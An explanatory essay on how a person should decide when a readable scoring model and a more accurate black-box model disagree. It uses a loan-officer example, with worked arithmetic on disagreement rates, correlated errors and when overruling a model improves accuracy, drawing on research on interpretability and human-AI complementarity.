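# How people decide when a transparent model and a more accurate black box disagree

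## Transparent models, black boxes and the person who decides

Banks, courts, hospitals and tax offices use statistical models to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay, whether police will rearrest a released prisoner, or whether a patient has a disease. Often a person still makes the final decision after seeing the prediction. If that person has predictions from two very different kinds of model, the predictions will sometimes conflict.

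A loan officer is reviewing an application from a self-employed plumber, and she has predictions from two models. One is a five-line scoring rule that adds or subtracts a point for things like a missed payment in the past year or a long record with the same bank. She can add up the points on paper, and the total predicts that the plumber will repay. The other model uses several hundred items from his banking history and predicts that he will default. Nobody at the bank can follow how it reaches its prediction, but over the past few years it has been right more often than the scoring rule. How should the officer decide whether to lend, and could a person who decides case by case be right more often than either model alone?

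The scoring rule is a transparent model, meaning that a person can follow its whole path from inputs to prediction. Many researchers call such models interpretable. Short rule lists, shallow decision trees and linear formulas with a few terms usually qualify. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a real example of about the same size, which predicts whether police will arrest someone within three years of release. It gives up to two points for earlier arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A small table converts the total into a risk. A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests scores 1, which means a risk of 50%; a 45-year-old with none scores minus 1, which means 11.9%. An algorithm picked those five lines from data, so this is a full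 machine-learning model despite its simplicity. Length also matters, because nobody could hold a decision tree with 200 conditions in mind, even though anyone can read a single branch. Rudin treats transparency as a matter of degree that each field has to define for itself.

A person cannot follow how a black box gets from inputs to prediction, either because the model is too complicated, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, needs more than 130 factors, but Rudin takes its documentation as a sign that people could follow the formula well enough if the company published it. The reason for the opacity makes little difference to an officer deciding a case.

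A common response is to keep the black box and attach an explanation afterwards. The explanation is typically a second, simpler model that copies most of the black box's predictions, or a display of the inputs that mattered most. On a screen it may look a lot like a scoring rule, but Rudin argues that it is not a transparent model. If it matched the black box everywhere, the bank could use it instead. Otherwise it misdescribes what the black box computed in some cases, and the officer cannot tell which ones. Even a model that copies the predictions well can compute them differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores in which race mattered, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well take no account of race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. She also shows heat maps of the image regions that most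 affected a classifier's output. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

More importantly for conflicts, an explanation describes the black box and adds no separate evidence about the plumber. If an explanation meant to copy the black box disagrees with it, the copy is inaccurate, whereas a scoring rule that disagrees gives the officer a second opinion. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) make the same distinction in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*. They pair a black box with readable rules that can replace it in a given case, and they stress that these rules compete with the black box rather than explain it.

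### Two advisors and a judge

Psychologists have a standard arrangement for studying people in roughly the officer's position, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One or more advisors make recommendations, and a judge, who is free to ignore them, makes the decision. In the usual experiment the judge first estimates some quantity, say the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate, then gives a final answer. Researchers compute the weight of advice:

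$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A judge who first estimates 400 km, sees advice of 600 km and settles on 500 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other feature that the meta-analysis examined independently predicted the weight.

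The loan officer is a judge with two advisors, both of them models. She can't choose an answer halfway between theirs, because the plumber will either repay or default, so results from studies of number-guessing apply only loosely to her decision.

In this literature, reliance means following a model's prediction. Overreliance is following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) focuses on overreliance in settings where a model outperforms people but a person may still have to decide. In a conflict case, where the two models give different predictions, a wrong decision involves both errors. If the officer refuses the plumber and he would have repaid, she has overrelied on the black box and underrelied on the scoring rule. Making her warier of black boxes in general would only swap some mistakes for others. She needs discrimination,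 which means following a model more often when it is right than when it is wrong. With enough of it, she could reach complementary performance, a better result than she or either model would get alone.

### Whether transparency costs accuracy

If the transparent model were as accurate as the black box, the bank would have much less reason to keep the black box. Rudin thinks transparent models can often be that accurate, and she calls it a myth that interpretability must come at the expense of accuracy. Her claim is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as ages, arrest counts and payment histories. She reports that when such data is properly prepared, neural networks and boosted decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list.

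Rudin cites several cases as evidence. A list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants for a black box and an explanation of it, but interpretable models did just as well, and one that Rudin had helped to build won a prize. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models let the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions significantly.

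Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset often allows many models that are about equally accurate but predict differently, which she calls the Rashomon set. She suspects that a large set probably contains a model simple enough to read, though she grants that finding it can be a very hard computation. Two models from the same set will conflict on some applicants even though neither is clearly more accurate, so closing the accuracy gap would not end conflicts. Rudin does not dwell on this consequence.

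*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out the case for putting accuracy before interpretability, then argues against it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, wrote in 2016 of an inherent tension between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The ethicist Alex John London applied this to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and he argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their physician can explain why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit.

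Rudin's cases do not refute this in general. Most of them use tabular data, and she concedes that the choice of algorithm matters a lot for images and speech, though she describes image classifiers with readable reasoning steps that came close to the accuracy of the black boxes they were based on. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained three black boxes and four interpretable models on each of two public-policy problems: predicting which Portuguese school students would fail, and predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. On both problems, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by less than a percentage point in overall accuracy. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they care how many of a model's flags are correct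 in the quarter it ranks highest. On that measure, the best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. For the students, both reached 77%.

Bell and colleagues then tested whether people understand transparent models better, as both sides of the dispute had largely assumed. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, and for each had to predict the output for a given student or house and identify the feature that affected the model's output most. Some of the black boxes came with an added explanation. On average, people did no better with the interpretable models and rated them as more confusing. With a decision tree, many picked the feature at the top or bottom of the diagram as the most important, contrary to the instructions. Bell and colleagues suspect that the additional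 detail overloads people.

The study undermines the assumption that people who use a readable model have understood it, but it does not establish that opacity has no disadvantages for them. The participants spent about ten minutes on the survey with nothing at stake, and the wording of the feature question confused some of them, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, neither task resembles the loan officer's, which is to notice that a line in the rule does not fit this plumber. That is a different skill from guessing what the rule will predict.

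### Accuracy on paper and results in practice

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate, interpretable system may leave patients better off than a more accurate black box, because a diagnosis helps patients only if a doctor acts on it. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Hatherley and colleagues cite research linking this aversion to systems that users perceive as opaque. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that doctors alone are right in 75% of cases, a black box in 90% and an interpretable system in 86%. If the doctors follow the black box half the time, regardless of whether it is right, they are right in 82.5% of cases. If they follow the interpretable system nine times out of ten, they are right in 84.9%.

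One objection is that these doctors should follow the black box more often. They would be right in 90% of cases if they always did, and patients suffer from the extra errors when they don't. Hatherley and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that designers have to build for the doctors who exist, even if those doctors' preference is a prejudice. They add that some clinicians want a system only to point them to suspicious regions of an image, and these clinicians may care more about understanding why it pointed there than about its overall accuracy.

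The weaker part of the argument is its empirical assumption that people follow an interpretable system more readily. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) found that people estimating apartment prices were no more likely to follow a clear model with few features than a black box with many. If doctors followed both systems in half of the cases, the more accurate one would again give the better result, 82.5% against 80.5%. Doctors treating patients may behave differently from people pricing apartments in an experiment, so the assumption may still hold in some hospitals, but someone would have to test it for each group of users.

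### Why show both predictions

In the cases so far, someone chooses one model in advance for all applicants. Pan and colleagues let the user choose case by case. In their customer credit example, a single readable rule can replace the black box for over 40% of customers and lowers accuracy by 0.2%. Two rules can replace it for over 70% and lower accuracy by 0.3%. Using the full rule list for every customer lowers accuracy by 2.8%, so nearly all of the loss comes from the last 30% of customers. A bank that used one model for everybody would either lose the full 2.8% or give up readable reasons for the many customers who could have them with almost no loss of accuracy.

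In that scheme, though, the user gives up a little accuracy for a reason she can read. The loan officer might hope to gain accuracy, because she may know things that neither model takes into account. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, that the judge has to add this in somehow, and that many judges may not know it is missing. With a transparent model they would see the omission. Similarly, if the officer has heard that the plumber just lost his largest customer, she can check the transparent model's five lines, see that none of them covers this, and for that reason side with the black box.

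The conflict itself is also a warning. If she saw only the black box's prediction, the plumber's file would look like any other predicted default, and she would have no particular reason to spend longer on it. *Dissenting Explanations* uses a similar idea, showing people a dissenting model's explanation in the hope that they will rely less on a wrong prediction. The more accurate model must be right in more than half of the yes-or-no cases on which the two conflict, but it can still be wrong in many of them, and the bank will get all of those wrong if it commits in advance to following the black box.

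An officer who sees both models can choose badly. If she sides with the scoring rule mainly because she likes being able to read it, the bank would have done better to follow the black box automatically.

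## What a conflict reveals about which model is right

The loan officer can use the bank's records to estimate how likely the black box is to be right about the plumber before she looks at the details of his case. She needs its accuracy on conflict cases alone. This can be much lower than its overall accuracy, which also includes the cases where both models made the same prediction.

Suppose the bank runs both models on 1,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows. Both models are right in 750 cases and both are wrong in 100. Only the black box is right in another 100, and only the transparent model in the remaining 50. Overall, the black box is right in 85% of cases and the transparent model in 80%. The models conflict in 150 cases, and the black box is right in 100 of those, or two thirds.

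A borrower either repays or defaults, so exactly one model is right in every conflict. The black box is right in two thirds of conflicts and the transparent model in one third. An officer who judges them by their overall accuracy, 85% for the black box and 80% for the transparent model, therefore overestimates how reliable both are in a conflict, though the black box is still twice as likely to be right.

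### Calculating the black box's accuracy on conflicts

Let *d* be the disagreement rate, the share of all cases on which the models conflict, and let *b* be the share of those conflicts in which the black box is right. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, add the same amount to each model's score. The difference between their overall accuracies therefore comes entirely from conflicts. It equals the share of cases that only the black box gets right minus the share that only the transparent model gets right, a step that *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) uses in a proof about competing classifiers. In symbols:

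$$A_{\text{black box}} - A_{\text{transparent}} = db - d(1-b) = d(2b-1)$$

Solving for *b* gives:

$$b = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{black box}} - A_{\text{transparent}}}{2d}$$

In the example, *b* is 0.5 + 0.05/0.30, or 66.7%. The bank can measure *d* without knowing outcomes by counting how often the predictions differ, but it needs both models' accuracies for the same kind of applicant.

If the officer accepts the shared prediction whenever the models agree, she is right in the 750 cases that both models get right. To beat both models, she then has to be right in more than 100 of the 150 conflicts. Her accuracy on the conflicts therefore has to exceed 66.7%, not 85%, but she still has to know something about when the black box fails.

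When the two models are equally accurate, the black box is right in exactly half of their conflicts, however often they conflict. Very small accuracy gaps have nearly the same effect. In the credit example from Pan and colleagues, using the first readable rule lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the rule and the black box conflict on 2% of all customers, the black box is right in only 55% of those conflicts. If they conflict on 0.5%, it is right in 70% of them.

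In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that if models of similar accuracy give highly conflicting predictions for a person, none of them is reliable for that person. They read the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They therefore propose that providers train several comparable models and tell users how much the predictions for each person conflict.

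### How the disagreement rate changes the odds

The conflicts between two models can vary widely even when each model's overall accuracy stays the same. In every row of this table, the black box is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and the transparent model in 800.

| Disagreement rate | Both right | Both wrong | Only black box right | Only transparent model right | Black box's accuracy on conflicts | Accuracy where the models agree |
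|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 84.2% |
| 10% | 775 | 125 | 75 | 25 | 75% | 86.1% |
| 15% | 750 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 66.7% | 88.2% |
| 29% | 680 | 30 | 170 | 120 | 58.6% | 95.8% |
| 35% | 650 | 0 | 200 | 150 | 57.1% | 100% |

The disagreement rate cannot fall below 5%, because the black box is five points more accurate and the models' accuracy can differ only on cases where they disagree. At that minimum, the black box is right in every conflict, so the officer makes a mistake every time they overrule it. The rate cannot exceed 35%, because each conflict involves an error by one of the models and their error rates, 15% and 20%, add up to 35%. At that maximum, the black box is right in only 57% of conflicts, and the transparent model is right in 150 cases that the black box gets wrong.

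*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper limit on how often two models disagree and notes that accuracy alone does not determine the rate. Two imperfect models may agree on everything. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of two models with 90% and 91% accuracy, which can disagree on as little as 1% of cases or as much as 19%. By the formula, the better model would be right in all of the conflicts at 1% and in about 53% of them at 19%. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment on college admissions, used two models that had almost identical average scores (5.4822 and 5.4821) but frequently diverged on the same applicant.

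The table also shows that a conflict should sometimes raise the officer's confidence in the black box. If the models disagree in 15% of cases, learning that they conflict should lower her confidence from 85% to 66.7%. If they disagree in only 5% of cases, it should raise her confidence to 100%. With these two accuracies, a conflict should raise her confidence when the disagreement rate is below about 7% and lower it when the rate is higher.

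Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they measured how often the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong. This happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of the pairs. It was rarer when the gap in accuracy was larger. In the 1,000-case example, the less accurate model is right and the more accurate one wrong on 5% of cases. If the two models in that example made their errors independently, this would happen on 12% of cases, and the models would conflict on 29%.

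These image classifiers were therefore more alike than independent models would be, which puts them nearer the top of the table. But a five-line scoring rule and a model with several hundred inputs may differ more than two image classifiers do, so the bank has to measure how alike its own two models are.

### From the average conflict to this plumber

The two-thirds figure is an average over all conflicts, and it can hide large differences between kinds of conflict. For example, the black box might predict default and the scoring rule repayment in 100 of the 150 conflicts, with the black box right in 55. In the other 50, the predictions would be reversed, with the black box right in 45. The average would still be two thirds, but the black box would be right only 55% of the time in conflicts like the plumber's. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020)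 keeps the two kinds of conflict separate when it compares the accuracy of the best possible predictor with that of any other. A bank with enough past conflicts could likewise calculate how often the black box is right in each kind.

Evidence about the particular case can shift the odds further. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, apply Bayes' rule to conflicts between two sources. In the loan officer's terms:

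$$\frac{P(\text{black box right} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{transparent model right} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{black box right})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{transparent model right})}$$

If *b* is two thirds, the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour of the black box. Suppose the officer notices something about the application that is three times as common in conflicts where the transparent model is right as in those where the black box is right. The odds become 2 to 3, and the black box has a 40% chance of being right. Even a striking fact does not change the odds if it is equally common in both kinds of conflict.

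The size of a disagreement may not help show which model is right. If the black box puts the plumber's risk of default at 95% and the scoring rule puts it at 10%, the officer may feel that the gap must help show which is right, but it would be just as wide if the figures were swapped. Pham Van and Tran prove that such a measure cannot help anyone choose between two sources if its values are distributed in the same way whichever source is right.

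Researchers tested what a conflict reveals using language models that answer questions from both supplied facts and what they learned in training. They kept each question the same, replaced the correct facts with false ones, and measured how far the supplied facts shifted a model's prediction of the next word. The shift was larger on average when the facts were false, so it helped detect them. But among the cases with false facts, the average shift was nearly the same whether the model could answer correctly by itself (0.375) or not (0.367). A method called AdaCAD gives the supplied facts more weight when this shift is larger. When the facts were false and the model could answer correctly by itself, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

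A loan officer is choosing between two models, not between a text and a model's memory, and the proof's premise may not hold for her models. If the black box gave extreme probabilities mainly when it was right, a wide gap between the two models' probabilities would favour the black box. She would need past cases to check whether it does.

### More than two possible answers

A doctor choosing among several diseases faces a different problem, because two models can give different diagnoses and both be wrong. Their accuracies on conflicts then add up to less than 1. If *n* is the share of conflicts in which neither model is right, the formula becomes:

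$$b = \frac{1-n}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{black box}} - A_{\text{transparent}}}{2d}$$

When there are more than two possible answers, the more accurate model can be wrong in most conflicts, which is impossible with only two. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) compared two neural networks that sort ImageNet photographs into many categories. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 25.2%, and VGG-16 had one of 29.0%. They disagreed on 23.3% of the images, and ResNet-50 was wrong in 62.4% of those conflicts. So VGG-16 was right in about 21% of the conflicts, and neither network was right in about 41%.

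A person who only picks between the two answers therefore cannot be right in about two fifths of these conflicts. If she always picked the right answer when one of the networks had it, the overall error rate would still be about 20%. If she could also give a third answer and was right in every conflict, it would fall to 10.7%. Fridman and colleagues report the 10.7% figure, but they assumed, without testing anyone, that the person never errs on these images, so it is the best a person could achieve. Most of the possible improvement comes from conflicts in which the person has to reject both predictions.

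### When both models are wrong together

Even a person who resolved every conflict correctly would leave an error rate of 10.7% in Fridman and colleagues' study, because she would see only the images on which the two networks disagreed. The networks gave the same answer on 76.7% of the images, and about 14% of those shared answers were wrong. In the loan example, the models agree in 850 cases and are wrong in 100 of them, or 11.8%. Those 100 cases make up two thirds of the black box's errors, and the officer gets no warning about them because two wrong models always agree when there are only two possible answers.

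If their errors were independent, models with error rates of 15% and 20% would both be wrong on 3% of the loans, or 30 rather than 100. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected from independent errors, which gives 3.3 in the loan example. On three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness, they found that models were reliably more likely to fail the same people when they shared training data. Results were mixed when the models were built from the same large pre-trained model, and depended on how the researchers had adapted it to each task.

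If the bank trained both models on loans made while building work was plentiful, both may wrongly predict that a plumber will repay in a downturn. Their agreement adds little evidence for the prediction, because the same gap in the records caused both errors.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as language models become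 more capable. Better models make fewer errors, but checking one against another may catch a smaller share of them.

The overlap in errors varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. For four pairs of models tested on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. In the loan example it is 40%.

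Shared training may explain only part of this overlap. Some applicants are hard for any model to predict, so two models built separately would still tend to fail on the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers include. The officer can estimate the error rate without knowing the cause. If 100 of the 850 shared predictions in the bank's records were wrong, she should expect about one in eight or nine shared predictions to be wrong for similar new applicants.

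## How a person can be more accurate than both models

The loan officer needs to get more than 100 of the 150 conflicts right to beat both models. Suppose she follows the black box in 85 of the 100 conflicts where it is right and in 20 of the 50 where it is wrong. She sides with the scoring rule in the other 30, so she is right in 115 of the 150 conflicts, or 76.7%. Adding the 750 cases that both models get right gives her 865 correct decisions out of 1,000, an accuracy of 86.5% compared with the black box's 85%.

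Let *h* be her arbitration accuracy, the share of conflicts in which her final answer is right. If she accepts all shared predictions, then:

$$A_{\text{person}} = A_{\text{black box}} + d(h-b)$$

The models disagree on only 15% of her cases, so raising her accuracy on those cases by ten percentage points adds 1.5 points to her overall accuracy. If she decided all of them correctly, she would reach 90% overall, the highest accuracy possible for anyone who accepts every prediction the models agree on.

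### When overruling the black box pays

The officer overruled the black box 45 times. Thirty of those decisions corrected an error and 15 introduced one, which is why she came out 15 cases ahead. Let *w* be the rate at which she overrules the black box in conflicts where it is wrong, and *r* the rate where it is right. She beats it if her corrections outnumber her new errors:

$$d(1-b)w > dbr \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{w}{r} > \frac{b}{1-b}$$

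With *b* at two thirds, the right-hand side is 2, so the rate at which she overrules the black box has to be more than twice as high when it is wrong as when it is right. Her rates are 60% and 15%, a ratio of 4. If she had overruled it in 30% of the conflicts where it was right, she would have corrected 30 errors and introduced 30, and been only as accurate as the black box.

The condition also means that more than half of her overrides have to be correct. With the models' overall accuracies unchanged, this is harder when they conflict less often. If they conflict in 10% of cases, the black box is right in 75% of those conflicts and the ratio has to exceed 3. If they conflict in 35% of cases, the ratio only has to exceed 1.33.

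An officer who cannot tell one conflict from another might reason that the black box is right two thirds of the time, so she should follow it two thirds of the time. That would be a mistake. If she picks those conflicts at random, her arbitration accuracy is:

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{3} = \frac{5}{9} = 55.6\%$$

That is well below the 66.7% she would get by always following the black box, and it lowers her overall accuracy to 83.3%. Following the black box in a random 90% of conflicts would give her 63.3%, which is still below 66.7%. If she can't tell which model is right in a given conflict, her best strategy is to follow the black box every time.

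The officer who reached 86.5% followed the black box in 105 of the 150 conflicts (70%), nearly the same rate. If she had chosen those 105 at random, she would have been right in about 85 conflicts, not 115. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives separate measures of how much a person advised by one AI loses by following it too much or too little, and by failing to tell cases apart. A bank that tracked only how often its officers followed the black box would see almost no difference between an officer who was more accurate than the black box and one who was less accurate.

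### The same condition for a person with a first judgement

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive an equivalent condition for a person who makes her own judgement, sees an AI's and then decides. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person on average, and she never changes an answer they share. She then achieves "synergy", their term for complementary performance, if and only if she keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong more often than she keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right. They call this "human correction".

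The loan officer has two models and may have no first judgement of her own, but the scoring rule can take the place of that judgement because the proof depends only on who was right in each case. She sides with the scoring rule 30 times when it is right and 15 times when it is wrong, so she meets the condition. The proof still holds if she uses other facts about the case, including ones that neither model uses. Because the proof is essentially a count of right and wrong answers, it applies to any pair of models with two possible answers, but it doesn't help her decide which predictions to overrule.

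The officer may also reject some predictions that the models share. Campagner and colleagues extend their result to this case. She is more accurate than both models only if her net gain from conflicts exceeds her net loss from rejecting shared predictions. If she corrected 8 wrong shared predictions but rejected 12 right ones, she would lose 4 of her 15 extra cases. The models share 750 right predictions and 100 wrong ones, so she would have to reject the wrong ones at more than 7.5 times the rate of the right ones to gain anything. She therefore needs much better evidence to overrule both models than to overrule the black box alone.

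When Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical studies, they found synergy in three. In all three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice, though in one study by only a percentage point. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, as the black box is at the bank, and the clinicians were still less accurate than the AI after seeing its advice. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

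The counts from those four studies suggest a different problem. The clinicians kept a right answer against a wrong AI about 85% to 91% of the time, so they had hardly stopped correcting it. But they also kept a wrong answer against a right AI 59% to 84% of the time. The radiologists reading knee scans, for example, overruled the AI in 91% of the conflicts where it was wrong and 84% of those where it was right, a ratio of 1.08 when they needed 1.27. However, they had given their own answers first and may have been reluctant to change them. An officer may find it easier to abandon a scoring rule that someone else wrote.

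### Telling conflicts apart

To overrule the black box more often when it is wrong than when it is right, the officer needs to observe something that differs between the two kinds of conflict. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a theorem that Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022 about combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's. The theorem assumes that cases are divided into types and that, within each type, the combined error rate lies between the person's and the algorithm's. If one of the two is at least as accurate as the other in every type, the combination cannot be more accurate overall than that one.

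When the 150 conflicts were split earlier by what the black box predicted, the black box was the better model in both groups, so knowing which way the models disagreed gave the officer no reason to overrule it. Suppose that 60 of the conflicts involve self-employed applicants, and that the black box is right in 20 of those and in 80 of the other 90. If the officer sided with the scoring rule for the self-employed and with the black box for everyone else, she would be right in 40 of the first group and 80 of the second. That makes 120 of the 150 conflicts and would bring her overall accuracy to 87%.

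The theorem's assumption can fail when an officer knows something that neither model's inputs contain, because she may then be more accurate than both models within a single type. Suppose the plumber earned little for three months because he broke his wrist, and he is now back at work. The black box's inputs include the low deposits but not the injury. If such temporary setbacks are more than twice as common in conflicts where the black box is wrong as in those where it is right, she should side with the scoring rule. Psychologists call these exceptions "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a trip to the cinema for a man who has just broken his leg.

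People who have information that an algorithm lacks do not automatically use it well. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, using the same weights for every product, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. The researchers call this bias naive advice weighting.

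Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products, and a shop manager guesses 140 for both. She has no particular reason for her first guess, and sales turn out to be 100. She bases her second guess on a promotion that is missing from the algorithm's data, and sales turn out to be 140. If she averages her guess with the algorithm's prediction, she gets 120 for both products and is wrong by 20 each time. She has given the algorithm too little weight for the first product and too much for the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

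In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%. The studies involve one algorithm and predictions of a number, but the loan officer could make a similar mistake by following the black box equally often whether or not she knows something that its inputs leave out.

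She also needs to know which model lacks the information. The scoring rule doesn't account for the loss of the plumber's largest customer, but the black box's prediction may already reflect the fall in payments. If so, counting the loss again as a reason to overrule or trust the black box could mislead her, so even a list of its inputs would be useful.

The officer may also be able to tell which model is right by checking the scoring rule's visible reasoning. For example, the rule might have subtracted a point for a missed payment that the bank recorded by mistake. Finding that error gives her a reason to follow the black box, but without other evidence she would have followed it anyway. She can therefore be more accurate than the black box only by overruling it in conflicts where she checked the rule and found nothing wrong.

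Suppose she finds a fault in 70 of the 100 conflicts where the scoring rule is wrong, and mistakenly finds one in 10 of the 50 where it is right. The rule then looks sound to her in 70 conflicts and is right in 40 of them. If she sides with it there and with the black box elsewhere, she makes 110 correct decisions. If she found only 40 of the faults, the rule would look sound in 100 conflicts but still be right in just 40 of them. She would then make 80 correct decisions, fewer than the 100 she would make by always siding with the black box.

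The officer's own judgement can also help if her errors differ from the models'. Suppose she assesses the plumber separately, and in conflicts between the models her assessment is right equally often whether the black box is right or wrong. She should let her assessment decide every conflict only if it is right in more than two thirds of them, because the black box is right in two thirds. Even if she is right less often, her judgement could still help, because she might be able to identify a smaller group of conflicts in which she is more accurate than the black box.

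### Why conflicts may be hard for people too

When two models disagree about an applicant, the applicant often has a mixed record, such as steady income but several missed payments, and a person may find the case hard for the same reason. An officer who judges 80% of all applicants correctly might judge only 62% correctly when the models disagree. If she decided all 150 of these cases herself, she would be right in 93, compared with 100 for the black box.

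But suppose that 62% comes from 60 conflicts in which she feels sure and is right 80% of the time, or 48 times, and 90 in which she is guessing. If the black box is right in two thirds of each group, it gets only 40 of the first 60 right. By using her own judgement in those 60 and following the black box in the other 90, she would be right in 108 conflicts and reach 85.8% accuracy overall. The gain disappears if her confidence is a poor guide to when she is right.

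Some indirect evidence suggests that people and models find the same cases hard. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data series, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.963, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.216. Asking the language model to reason against the obvious answer reduced the ForecastBench correlation to 0.498 and made the correlation for the experiments negative, but no other prompt produced a negative correlation.

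Part of this overlap arises because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so that part is little evidence of how people or models think. Byun and Wilder also did not separately analyze questions on which two models disagree. If the pattern does extend to loans, the officer will tend to miss the conflicts in which the black box is wrong, because she makes the same mistake. That lowers *w* in the override condition and shrinks or eliminates the gain.

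### What a readable model adds in theory

In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) argue mathematically that a person decides better with an interpretable model than with a black box. In their set-up, a model calculates how strongly its data favour one answer and sends a coarse version of the result to a person, who combines it with her own evidence. They treat a black box as a model that can send only two messages, such as "repay" and "default", and an interpretable model as one that can send more.

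If a model predicts default for 80% of the borrowers who later default and 20% of those who repay, its warning favours default by 4 to 1. A loan officer who starts with even odds, and whose own evidence favours repayment by 3 to 1, should follow the warning. But suppose the model separates its warnings into strong and weak ones. It gives strong warnings for 60% of future defaulters and 5% of repayers, so they favour default by 12 to 1. It gives weak warnings for 20% of future defaulters and 15% of repayers, so they favour default by only 4 to 3. The officer should still follow a strong warning, but her own evidence outweighs a weak one.

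Varshney and colleagues prove that more levels increase the Chernoff information, which measures how well the evidence separates the two answers. This measure determines how fast the lowest achievable error rate falls as more evidence of the same kind comes in. They conclude that a person with an interpretable model will make fewer errors. The extra levels help with a single decision only if they sometimes change it, as the weak warning does here.

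How far this applies to the officer depends on the assumptions. A black box that reports a 95% risk of default sends more than two messages, so it would count as interpretable under this definition. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish a readable rule from an opaque score rounded into a few categories. It gives a reason to show the officer how strongly each model favours its prediction, but no separate reason to show her how the model reached it.

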